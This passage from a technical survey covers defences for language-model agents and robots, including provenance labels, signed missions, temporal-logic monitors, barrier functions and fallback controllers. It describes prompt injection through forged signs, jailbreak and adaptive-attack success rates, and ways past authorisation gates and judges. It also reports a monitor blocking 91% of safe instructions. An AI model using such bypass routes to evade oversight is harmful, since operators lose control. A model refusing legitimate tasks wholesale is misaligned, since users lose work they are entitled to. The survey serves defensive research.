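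Progent applies least privilege to software agents by checking each tool call against rules for the current task. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, though the researchers warn that this attack may have been weak. With Progent, the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the share of tasks it completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. A language model writes Progent's rules, so an attacker may be able to influence them.

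Progent also did well in a second adaptive test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Once the attacks could adapt, their success rate rose against every defence except Progent. This is encouraging evidence that rules outside the model are harder to defeat than filters.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

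In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into a planner model that receives only trusted input and can use tools, and a reader model that processes untrusted text but has no tools. The design that reduces a sign to a few fixed fields uses the same split.

Separating the planner from the reader doesn't protect the values that the reader passes on. Suppose the operator tells the robot to take a package to the station named on the label. The planner correctly decides to have the label read and then drive to that station. If someone has changed the label to Station 103, the robot will follow the correct plan but deliver the package to the wrong ward.

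CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with this by recording where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted form of Python, without seeing any untrusted data.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the reader extracts it.
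3. The interpreter stores each value with tags that record its sources and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

In the example, "Station 103" would have a tag showing that it came from the camera. A policy that accepts destinations only from the operator or the dispatch system would deny the trip.

A sandbox, which limits an agent to certain functions, can't make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can still send stolen data in a plausible message. Similarly, a sandbox that lets the robot drive to nurse stations also lets it drive to the wrong one.

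Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, the simulated office assistant, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. They add that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

CaMeL is not designed to stop planted text from producing a misleading summary. Its designers also showed that information can leak through the system's behaviour (a side channel). For example, if a robot visits an isolation room only when a patient's test is positive, anyone watching the corridor can learn the result.

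### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's planner writes its program in advance. FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the agent choose each step as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the labels combine too:

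trusted + untrusted → untrusted

readers {Ana, Ben, Cleo} + readers {Ben, Cleo, Dev} → readers {Ben, Cleo}

For consequential actions, such as sending money, a policy can require that only trusted data influenced the decision. But once an ordinary agent had read a single untrusted notice, everything it generated afterwards would count as untrusted, and the policy would block nearly every useful action.

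FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted text with a placeholder, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the planner needs information from the text, it can query a separate model that has no tools and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.

In the hospital, the planner would receive only a signal that the camera had found a notice. It could then have the reader check whether the notice reports a closure. A "yes" would still be untrusted, but it is only one bit and can't contain an instruction. The policy could let that answer trigger a query to the dispatch system, but not a change of destination.

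Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The placeholders are therefore useful mainly because they let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without attacks.

| Kind of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
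|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks had little effect on the basic agent's travel tasks because the policy let many travel tools run on untrusted data. FIDES did worse on these tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of them. Both models are now old, and performance would probably drop less with current ones.

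Blocking every attack depends on labelling data accurately. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that AgentDojo's attacks use, but a hospital would have no list of the fields an attacker might use. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. A user could also paste hostile text into an order, making the text look like the user's own. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues add that a system may still need a classifier to catch insiders and data from mislabelled sources.

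Correct labels also don't guarantee a sensible decision. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a payment suspicious because the amount was large, without reading the description, and changed the password. The change broke no rule, because the amount came from a trusted field.

### The tasks these designs lose

Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the agent's context untrusted, so the policy blocked the payment as intended, and the user's bill went unpaid.

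Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn*'s own 60 tasks all require replanning, and each contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. They average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, were much less useful on *AgentDyn*'s tasks.

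How much a task loses depends on what the user leaves open. Ma and colleagues distinguish three cases, which in a hospital might look like this:

- **Everything specified:** "Take this package to Station 101."
- **A value left open:** "Take this package to the station on its label."
- **The action left open:** "Do what the note on the ward door asks."

Attacks succeeded far more often when the user left the choice of action open. A strict policy would block such a task, since the action has to come from untrusted text. A hospital can avoid much of this problem by specifying deliveries in full, but a household robot's owner will often want to give open-ended instructions such as "follow the recipe".

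One partial solution is to write a plan with branches, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) does for agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The planner writes the whole program before it has seen the screen, including what to do in different situations. A separate vision model then identifies which situation applies. For the delivery robot, one branch might be "if a notice reports a closure, ask dispatch". A forged notice could still trigger that branch, so every branch has to be safe to follow. The planner also has to anticipate each situation, which is easier in a hospital corridor than in a stranger's kitchen.

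### A signed order for the hospital robot

Chepuri and Srivastava's AuthGuard-R lets the planner read the notice and revise its plan freely, but separate software checks each proposed action against an order that the planner cannot alter.

When the operator asks for a delivery, software converts the request into a structured mission that specifies the robot, the package, the permitted actions, the regions the robot may enter, any limits such as speed, and the expiry time. A language model may suggest these entries, but the operator has to confirm them. If the request is ambiguous, the software asks for clarification. The operator then signs the mission with a secret key. Any later change to the mission invalidates the signature.

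When the planner proposes an action, the surrounding software puts it into a standard form and attaches a provenance label to each field. The label records the source of the value, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera, a microphone or the model itself, but not whether the value is true. Because the planner doesn't assign the labels, it can't label a camera reading as an operator's command.

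Only certain sources may change each field. A trusted position sensor may update the robot's location, but only an operator or supervisor may set the destination, the package or permission to record video. Each field needs its own label because the planner's input contains both the signed order and the forged notice, and a single label for the whole input would be wrong for one of them.

Suppose the planner has read the notice and proposes a trip to Station 103 at 14:10. An authorisation gate checks it like this:

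| Field | Signed mission | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | This robot | This robot | Pass |
| Package | P1 | P1 | Pass |
| Region | Public corridor | Public corridor | Pass |
| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:10 | Pass |
| Destination | Station 101 | Station 103 | **Fail** |
| Source of destination | Operator or supervisor | Camera | **Fail** |

A separate safety gate checks for physical danger. It finds a clear corridor and a normal speed, so it approves the trip. It is right to do so, because the trip is safe. But the robot moves only if both gates approve:

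execute = authorised AND safe

If Station 101 really has closed, the operator can sign a new mission for Station 103, and the gate will accept it. The gate therefore doesn't have to distinguish a genuine notice from an identical forgery, because someone can phone the station to check. The drawback is that checking delays the delivery of the medicine.

Chepuri and Srivastava also prove a limit on the attacker's chance of getting an unauthorised action past the gate:

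chance of bypass ≤ chance of forging a signature + chance of finding a hash collision

The operator signs a short digest, or hash, of the mission. If two different missions had the same digest, called a collision, an attacker could reuse a genuine signature. With modern cryptography, the chances of a collision or a forged signature are negligible. The proof assumes that the gate's software works correctly, that it has correct information about the robot, and that nobody has stolen the operator's key. These assumptions are much more likely to fail than the cryptography.

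### What 240 trials tested

In the 240 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the injected change 23 times out of 120 and Qwen2.5 7B 86 times out of 120. The gate rejected all 109 of the resulting actions. The design roughly guarantees this result if the software records each action correctly, because the gate then only has to detect a mismatched field. The trials are mainly useful for checking that the software records actions correctly from real planner output.

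They tested some kinds of attack more thoroughly than others. In 40 of the trials, the attacker tried to make a planner use a function outside the mission, such as a camera. Neither planner complied, so the gate had no such requests to reject.

A separate test used 11 unauthorised actions that the researchers had written by hand. The safety gate alone accepted all 11, while the two gates together rejected them all. The researchers had chosen actions that were physically safe, so the safety gate's result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The combined system also accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test, but with so few cases, the true rate of wrongly rejected actions could be as high as 35% at 95% confidence.

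No robot, simulated or real, carried out the plans. The tests therefore don't show whether the planner would find an acceptable plan after a rejection or keep proposing Station 103 and leave the medicine in the corridor. Chepuri and Srivastava plan to connect the gate to a full simulator and to robot control software.

### Asking a person

Some actions are too dangerous to allow on one person's authority. Chepuri and Srivastava require more approvals for riskier actions. Driving along a public corridor might need only the operator's approval, while entering a restricted area might also need a supervisor's. Disabling a safety interlock might need approval from three of five named people, so an attacker who had stolen two of their keys still couldn't approve it.

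Each approval should cover one action in one version of a mission, and expire soon afterwards. Otherwise, the planner could use an approval for one restricted room to enter them all. Ordinary software should also decide how risky an action is, because the planner could avoid a second approval by describing the action as routine.

Human approval can be a weak safeguard if the system asks for it too often. Suppose a robot requests 40 approvals a day and one request a month results from an attack. Someone who approves everything without looking will be right about 99.9% of the time, so they have little reason to start checking. Costa and colleagues warn of this confirmation fatigue, and add that attackers can try to manipulate the approver directly. Of the 41 defences that Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed, ten rely on people in some way. The reviewers consider it an open question how willing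 and able users are to do this work.

Approval is most useful when reserved for a few critical functions, so that requests are rare enough to get attention. If the approval screen shows only the planner's explanation, the planner can repeat the forged notice's false claim and mislead the approver. A better screen would show the signed destination, the proposed destination and a photograph of the notice, with a reminder to call Station 101.

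### Ways past the gate

Permissions can be too broad. If a busy operator signs a mission that allows delivery to any of 50 nurse stations, the gate will approve the trip to Station 103. In an early test of AuthGuard-R, the mission allowed a return to base but left out the condition that the battery be low, so the gate wrongly accepted an action until the researchers added the missing rule. Li, Wen and colleagues found that Progent became much less useful in their more complex tasks because it is hard to write accurate permissions for a large set of tools. People who are repeatedly blocked by narrow permissions may be tempted to loosen them too much.

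False data can also do harm inside an authorised task. If another box has P1's label on it, the robot may carry the wrong medicine to the right station, and every field will match the mission. Wang, Li and colleagues tested attacks that use only permitted tools but change a value or mislead the agent about a condition. Progent and another strong defence did little better than no defence. Both check whether an action is permitted, which doesn't reveal whether the agent had good reasons for it.

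Even a correct rule gives the wrong answer when it relies on false information about the robot. If the positioning system reports that the robot is at Station 101 when it is at Station 103, the gate will approve the handover at the wrong station. The gate also keeps a register of completed missions so nobody can replay an old order. If an earlier copy of the register is restored after a crash, an old order could become valid again. The register and the positioning system therefore need as much protection as the signing key.

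The last weakness is in the middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's parts, such as the widely used ROS 2. If any program on the robot's network can send commands to the motors, an attacker doesn't have to deceive the planner or the gate. Chepuri and Srivastava exclude this case from their proof. As a precaution, they suggest SROS2, the security extension for ROS 2, which can verify which program sent each message. Liu and colleagues list middleware and networking among the areas that researchers have studied relatively little.

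The robot itself also needs an identity that nobody can fake. A mission for a small delivery robot should not work on a powerful industrial arm that accepts the same commands. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest tying the identity to a certificate or security chip in the machine, because an intruder could change a name sent over the network. They also warn that if the gate crashes, the software that starts and restarts the robot's programs must not let the controller take commands straight from the planner.

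## Can dangerous actions be caught before they are carried out?

An action can match the operator's signed order and still hurt someone. The delivery robot might take the right package to the right station but drive too fast, or hit a patient who has fallen in the corridor. A runtime monitor, which runs outside the model, checks the model's output for such dangers. It can check the written plan, each function call, and the movement itself.

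### Plan, function call and movement

| Level | What the monitor checks | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Go through the isolation room to Station 101" | A forbidden room on the route | A dangerous speed that the plan doesn't mention |
| Function call | drive_to(Station 101, speed = 3.0) | A speed above the limit | A patient who steps into the corridor |
| Movement | Wheel speeds, many times a second | A collision about to happen | A delivery to the wrong ward |

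A monitor should check the commands the controller will execute, because the model's explanation of them may be wrong. For example, a model might write that it will carry the medicine slowly and carefully, then call the driving function with a speed of 3 metres per second. The model generates the explanation and the speed separately, with nothing to ensure that they match, and the controller uses only the speed. Liu and colleagues warn that a harmless explanation can accompany altered coordinates, speeds or grasp targets, so filtering language is not enough.

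Later checks can use better information about the scene, but the robot may already have carried out part of the plan. In one test of a monitor called RoboSafe, a robot arm had picked up a knife before the monitor stopped it from swinging the blade.

### One rule in temporal logic

To check a plan automatically, software needs rules with an exact meaning. Many robot monitors use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. It adds four operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not": G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until).

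Suppose the rule is that the robot must never enter the isolation room. With "!" for "not", the rule becomes:

G(!goto(isolation_room))

Software converts this formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a plan one step at a time and keeps track of whether the plan has broken the rule. For this rule it needs only two states, "fine" and "violated". Take a plan with two steps:

1. goto(corridor): the automaton starts in "fine" and stays there.
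2. goto(isolation_room): the automaton moves to "violated", and no later step can bring it back.

The plan ends in "violated", so the software rejects it, and persuasive wording cannot change this result. If the second step were goto(station_101), the plan would end in "fine" and the software would accept it.

Rules can also cover order. For a robot that must not block a fire exit, a designer could write:

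G(goto(fire_exit) → F(!goto(fire_exit)))

Under this formula, whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must later do something else, so a plan that ends at the exit fails. But the formula mentions only actions, so a robot that drove to the exit and then answered a question would satisfy it while still blocking the door. A rule about the robot's position would be better.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

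Writing formulas by hand for every building would take far too long, and the right ones change as people and objects move. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, uses a language model to write them for the current scene. It works like this:

1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes general safety rules in ordinary language and lists the functions the robot can perform.
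2. As the robot moves, its sensors build a map of the regions it can reach, the objects in them and the connections between them.
3. A second language model, separate from the planner, applies each rule to the map and writes temporal-logic constraints. If the map shows a person in region 4, the rule against harming people might become G(!goto(region_4)).
4. Ordinary software combines the constraints into one automaton and runs the planner's proposed steps through it.
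5. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with a safe one.

The second model never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner does not reach it. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model because the rest of the system relies on it. They say the replacement plan follows the original wherever the constraints allow, but their published algorithm falls back on the constraints alone, many of which a robot could satisfy by standing still.

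The main tests used a GPT-4o planner in a simulated laboratory, office floor and office park. The three safety rules were to respect privacy, harm no one and avoid hazardous areas. The researchers wrote 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, and tried each in all three settings.

Without RoboGuard, the planner refused almost all of these requests when they contained no jailbreak. With jailbreaks from RoboPAIR, it produced the harmful behaviour in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's constraints and map, and use them to revise the jailbreak, the rate was 5.2%.

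The researchers then tested the system on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. All 35 jailbroken requests worked without RoboGuard, and none worked with it. With so few trials, the true success rate of attacks against RoboGuard could still be as high as 8% at 95% confidence.

RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, but these were errands such as inspecting a plant or finding a lost computer, and none required the robot to approach a person. A delivery robot has to approach people, so it could not do its job under a constraint that closed off every region with a person in it.

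Other researchers got weaker results. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, reran RoboGuard on the same 70 requests. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, and 10.0% when the attacker could adapt. In the household tests by Wang and colleagues, hazards still occurred in 24% of trials. The robot in the original tests could do little more than drive around and inspect objects, so a list of places to avoid probably covers much more of the danger for it than for a household robot, which can pour, heat and break things.

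### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that every plan RoboGuard outputs satisfies the generated constraints, whatever the planner proposed. Even an attacker who completely controls the planner therefore cannot get a plan that violates those constraints past the automaton.

The theorem does not show that the constraints are right. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the failures in their tests to missing or unsuitable constraints. For example, the second model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. Removing that model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of tests.

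Taheri and colleagues found clearer mistakes. In one scene, the danger was an oven left on with its door open. The model wrote a constraint forbidding the robot to switch the oven off, and the automaton, applying that constraint correctly, approved a plan to leave it on. In another scene, the constraints banned switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not unplugging it.

The theorem also assumes that the map is accurate. If a person is missing from it, the model has no basis for writing a constraint that protects them. An attacker may be able to exploit this, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures. The second model, which writes the constraints, is shielded from the user but still receives the map. If the mapping software copied the words of a sign into the map, they would reach this model. The published tests used only jailbreaks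 from the user, so the model's response to such text is untested.

Nor does the theorem cover authorisation, which needs a separate check such as the one Chepuri and Srivastava propose.

### RoboSafe, LogicGuard and RuleGraph

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a monitor that checks each action just before the robot performs it. A vision-language model writes short tests in code, and ordinary software runs them. Some tests check the current scene. For example, turning on a microwave is dangerous if there is a fork inside, so a test checks the contents first.

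Other tests check the order of actions. One kind requires an earlier step, such as removing the fork before turning on the microwave. Another requires a later step within a set number of actions, such as turning off the stove. A third requires two actions to follow each other immediately. RoboSafe blocks an action that fails a test about the scene. When an action fails a test about order, RoboSafe inserts the missing step and then returns to the original plan.

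In simulated homes, RoboSafe cut the share of hazardous instructions that the robot carried out from 84.1% to 4.8%. Most were openly unsafe requests. Against one fixed type of jailbreak, the rate fell from 86.9% to 5.2%. The researchers argue that RoboSafe resists jailbreaks because its reasoning relies on observations and past actions. But its model also uses the user's instruction to write the tests that check the order of actions, so an attacker who knew the design might be able to influence those tests.

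It is unclear how much the monitor disrupts ordinary work. According to *RoboSafe*, robots using it completed 89% of safe tasks. Wang and colleagues found that it blocked 91% of safe instructions and cut task completion from 65% to 11%, which they attribute to oversensitive tests. The two studies used different planning set-ups, which may explain part of the gap. A hospital would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own deliveries.

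LogicGuard, which Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) introduced, learns its rules from experience. One language model acts, and a second reviews completed runs and writes temporal-logic rules to prevent the same mistakes. A typical rule has this form:

G(condition → X(permitted or forbidden action))

Under one LogicGuard rule, for example, an agent in the game Minecraft that already has a wooden pickaxe must not make another. LogicGuard raised the share of simulated household tasks completed from 47% to 72%, and cut failed actions in Minecraft from 23% to 4.5%. The household gain may partly reflect extra attempts, since the reviewing model worked on tasks the agent had failed and the agent then tried them again.

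These tests included no attackers, and LogicGuard would need changes to handle them. It deletes a learned rule if the agent tries to break it too many times. This is sensible for a mistaken efficiency rule, but a deceived planner could remove a safety rule by repeatedly trying to break it. Learning from failure is also a poor way to identify dangers such as a robot crushing someone's foot, because the injury could happen before the rule is learned. Gokhale and colleagues allow for fixed safety rules written by experts, but used none in the household tests.

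The newest of these designs, Taheri and colleagues' RuleGraph, is meant for requests that mix safe and unsafe tasks, such as putting an oven mitt on the counter and leaving the oven on with its door open. RuleGraph first splits a request into parts and discards the harmful ones. It then makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule and merges the plans in pairs until one remains, checking each merged plan against all the rules it has to satisfy. If RuleGraph can't find a plan that satisfies every rule, it refuses.

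RuleGraph produced no harmful plans on the 70 jailbroken requests from the RoboGuard tests, even when the attacker could see the results of its internal checks and adapt. On 97 longer requests, most of which had both harmful and harmless parts, it again produced no harmful plans and handled 83.5% of the requests correctly. RoboGuard handled only 16.5% correctly, mainly because it accepts or rejects a plan as a whole. RuleGraph also completed all 40 requests in a harmless set.

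These results are impressive, but they come from plans that no robot carried out. RuleGraph also has no theorem like RoboGuard's. Its rules are in ordinary language, and a language model decides whether a plan obeys them. None of the 70 adaptive attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be about 4%.

| Monitor | Did it face attackers? | Harmful outcomes without and with it | Ordinary tasks with it |
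|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | Yes, including adaptive ones | 92.3% → 2.3%; 5.2% against the best-informed attacker | All completed, but the tasks were simple |
| RoboSafe | Mostly unsafe requests, plus one fixed type of jailbreak | 84.1% → 4.8%; 86.9% → 5.2% with the jailbreak | 89% completed in its own tests, 11% in Wang and colleagues' |
| LogicGuard | No | Not measured | 72% completed, up from 47% |
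| RuleGraph | Yes, including adaptive ones | 98.6% → 0%; 0% against adaptive attackers | 40 of 40 completed |

The figures come from different tasks, so they cannot rank the four monitors.

### Limits on function calls

The simplest check on a function call is a limit on each parameter. For the delivery robot, software might accept only speeds between 0 and 1 metre per second and destinations on an approved list. It would reject the speed of 3.0 in the earlier example, whatever explanation came with it. These limits are quick to check and easy for an engineer to review.

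Fixed limits miss dangers that depend on the situation. A speed of 0.8 metres per second is fine in an empty corridor but not beside a patient on crutches. A combination of parameters can also be dangerous even when each is within its limit, such as a permitted speed with a heavy load on a ramp.

The monitor AgentSpec checks each action and the robot's situation against a fixed set of hand-written rules. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it blocked only 3.4% of safe instructions and added almost no computing time. But it lowered the hazard rate from 47.7% to 35.6%, the smallest reduction of any monitor they tested.

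### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position the machine could end up in after a command, allowing for uncertainty in how it moves. The monitor rejects the command if any of those positions is unsafe.

Suppose the delivery robot receives a command to drive at 1 metre per second for half a second and then brake. Its actual speed may be up to 10% higher or lower, and it slows by 2 metres per second every second. In the worst case, it travels at 1.1 metres per second:

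distance before braking = 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 m

braking distance = 1.1² / (2 × 2) ≈ 0.30 m

The robot therefore stops within 0.85 metres. The monitor can allow the command if the nearest obstacle is a stationary trolley 1 metre away, but not if the trolley is 0.8 metres away. For a moving person, the monitor would also have to calculate where the person could be by the time the robot stops.

Huang and colleagues describe two systems that apply this to language models. One estimates reachable sets from data and uses them to remove unsafe actions while the robot is working. The other, SanDRA, is for driving and allows only actions whose reachable sets stay within safe bounds.

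### Control barrier functions

A reachable-set check usually accepts or rejects a command. A control barrier function can instead adjust the command by just enough to keep it safe. The designer chooses a function h that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The monitor then requires:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant that the designer sets. The machine may approach the edge, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it must approach.

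Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall. If x is its distance from the wall in metres, then h = x − 0.5. When the robot drives towards the wall at speed v, h falls at the same rate, so the condition becomes:

v ≤ γ(x − 0.5)

With γ set to 1 per second, a planner's command to drive at 1 metre per second would have these results:

| Distance from wall | Highest permitted speed | Speed after the check |
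|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The check does not change the command until the robot is 1.5 metres away, then slows the robot smoothly. In three dimensions, *ProbeAct* (2026) writes the condition as ∇h · u ≥ −γh, where u is the commanded velocity and ∇h points in the direction where h increases fastest. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these filters as fast and minimally invasive. Researchers now add them to vision-language-action models without retraining the models.

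*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) adapts the method to models that produce several movements at once by applying the safety condition to the whole sequence. In a test, a real robot knocked over a bottle without the filter. With the filter, it went around the bottle and finished its task.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the filter's commands. In the wall example, a heavily loaded robot might slow by only 0.4 metres per second per second, so it would need 1.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. If it began to brake 1.5 metres from the wall, it would stop 0.25 metres away, well inside the margin. The designer would have to include the robot's braking limit in the condition. The standard filter that *LIBERO-Safety* describes also has a slack term, which lets the machine break the condition to some extent.

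A safety filter also has to let the robot touch things. *ProbeAct*, which uses barriers to help a robot recover from failed attempts, turns its filter off while the arm grasps and carries an object. That may be reasonable for its purpose, but a security monitor with the same exemption would offer no protection while the robot carried a dangerous object, such as a knife.

Both kinds of movement check depend on accurate distances, so an attacker who can forge the laser scanner's readings could defeat them. Neither covers the purpose of a movement. According to Huang and colleagues, logical checks cover plans but not continuous motion, while barrier functions cover motion but not the planner's reasoning. They cite one system, SAFER, that addresses both planning and motion, using a second language model to add safety checks to the plan and barrier functions to correct the movements.

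### Language models as judges

Designers cannot write a rule for every danger in a home or hospital, but a language model acting as a judge can use general knowledge to recognise dangers they did not think of, such as putting bleach in a drinking glass. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model trained to classify unsafe content, cut the hazard rate to 20.1% when it checked the text of the request. AgentSpec's hand-written rules cut it only to 35.6%, and the two blocked similar shares of safe instructions (2.7% and 3.4%). MADRA, in which several language models debate each request, cut the hazard rate to 13.4%.

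When Wang and colleagues gave Llama Guard the robot's camera image as well as the plan, the share of attacks it missed rose from 44% to 66%. They suggest that the mostly ordinary contents of the image distracted it from the attack. But its false alarm rate also fell, from 22% to 12%, so the image may have made Llama Guard less likely to flag anything. The attackers had not tampered with these images, and a sign planted by an attacker in the camera's view could cause it to miss even more attacks.

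A judge offers little protection if the same text deceives both it and the planner, which is more likely when the two share a model or a camera image. *CaMeLoT* also notes that attackers can optimise text to fool a judge directly.

Adding stages doesn't help if the later ones build on the first one's mistake. SafePlan, another of the systems that Taheri and colleagues tested, screens a request, derives safety conditions from it, and later checks the plan against those conditions. When a request presented removing the carbon monoxide detector as part of a routine audit, the screening stage accepted it. The next stage made the removal part of the goal, and the final check confirmed that the plan achieved that goal.

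The better designs restrict what the judge receives. RuleGraph's planner has to explain how each plan avoids harm, but the judge checks only the plan's actions and never sees the explanation. For the delivery robot, a judge could receive the proposed function call, the signed order and a map from trusted sensors, but no text read from walls. It would miss genuine warnings on signs unless a separate reader passed them on as fixed fields.

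A judge can also be useful without the power to approve actions. If it can only add objections to those from the fixed rules and movement checks, an attacker who fools it into missing a dangerous action must still get past those rules and checks. The attacker could still try to provoke false objections to keep the robot from working.

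## What should a machine do when its model can no longer be trusted?

When a monitor rejects a command, the machine has no command to follow. The delivery robot still has to do something in the next tenth of a second, and after several rejections in a row, its planner may well be faulty or under attack. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot will do in these situations.

A fail-safe machine stops, or moves to another safe state, and stays there. A fail-operational machine keeps running with fewer functions, because stopping would be dangerous. In a handover, a person takes control. Many machines need a combination of these. For example, a drone can hover until a pilot takes over.

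### Why stopping is not always safe

| Machine | If it simply stops | A better response |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | Usually safe, but it may drop its load or keep someone pinned | Hold still, keep its grip and wait for a person |
| Drone in flight | It falls | Hover, then land under a simpler controller |
| Hospital ventilator | The patient may get no air | Return to the last settings a clinician approved, and sound an alarm |

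An ordinary technical failure in Wuhan showed that stopping can put passengers at risk. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis froze at once, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. The police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The doors opened, but the broadcaster DZRH reported that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

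Even a robot arm on a bench can stop unsafely. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a model start a task in simulation, then passed control partway through to a version trained not to do that task. Some of these versions refused to turn on a stove when they started the task themselves, but always turned it on when they took over in the middle. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. One training method cut completion of forbidden tasks from 99.7% to 11.7% but raised drops and other physical incidents from 12.1% to 27.5%, an increase that would not have shown up in a test that counted only completed tasks.

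The researchers' own method, SAFI, trains the model to hold still and leave its gripper as it is at every stage of the forbidden task. Completion of that task fell to 1.3%, with no physical incidents. SAFI suits only tasks in which holding still is safe. The researchers checked this beforehand with a scripted hold. Because the fallback is part of the model, an input that misleads the model might also disable the fallback.

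A robot arm can also retreat to an earlier safe position. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added separate software that predicts collisions and dropped objects, saves safe positions along the way, and moves the arm back to a recent one when the risk gets too high. This cut hazards by roughly 70% without reducing task success. After a retreat, the software queries the same model again. That makes sense after a clumsy movement, but if a hostile note on the table caused the problem, the note would still be there and the model could easily make the same mistake.

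### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers had a design for this problem long before language models could control robots. The Simplex architecture has three parts:

- **An advanced controller** does the job well, but nobody has verified it. In the delivery robot, this is the language model and the software that turns its plans into motion.
- **A simple controller** can do much less, but engineers have verified it. It might only be able to brake, or to creep to the side of the corridor.
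- **A switch**, also verified, decides in every control cycle which of the two drives the motors.

Lui Sha, who developed Simplex, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates it with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified, one slow but verified. The fast program may rearrange a list but not change its contents. If it finishes on time and a quick check confirms that the list is in order, the system uses the result. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list.

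A robot's command often has no right answer to check against, so Simplex checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. If it might not, the switch rejects the command. Otherwise, the switch lets the advanced controller's command through, even though the command may be a mistake.

The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

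The fallback can be an active manoeuvre. In Auto GCAS, an aircraft system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), it is a preset roll and pull. For machines that use large AI models, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest emergency braking, a safe hover or restricted speed. They separate the model's capability from its authority, so it may propose anything but controls the machine only while the safety conditions hold. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that current systems increasingly have layers of safety checks but typically lack a verified fallback with a precise rule for switching to it.

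### When to switch, and when to switch back

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can start there and keep the machine in recoverable states from then on.

Suppose the delivery robot has a heavy load, travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second per second. Its stopping distance is:

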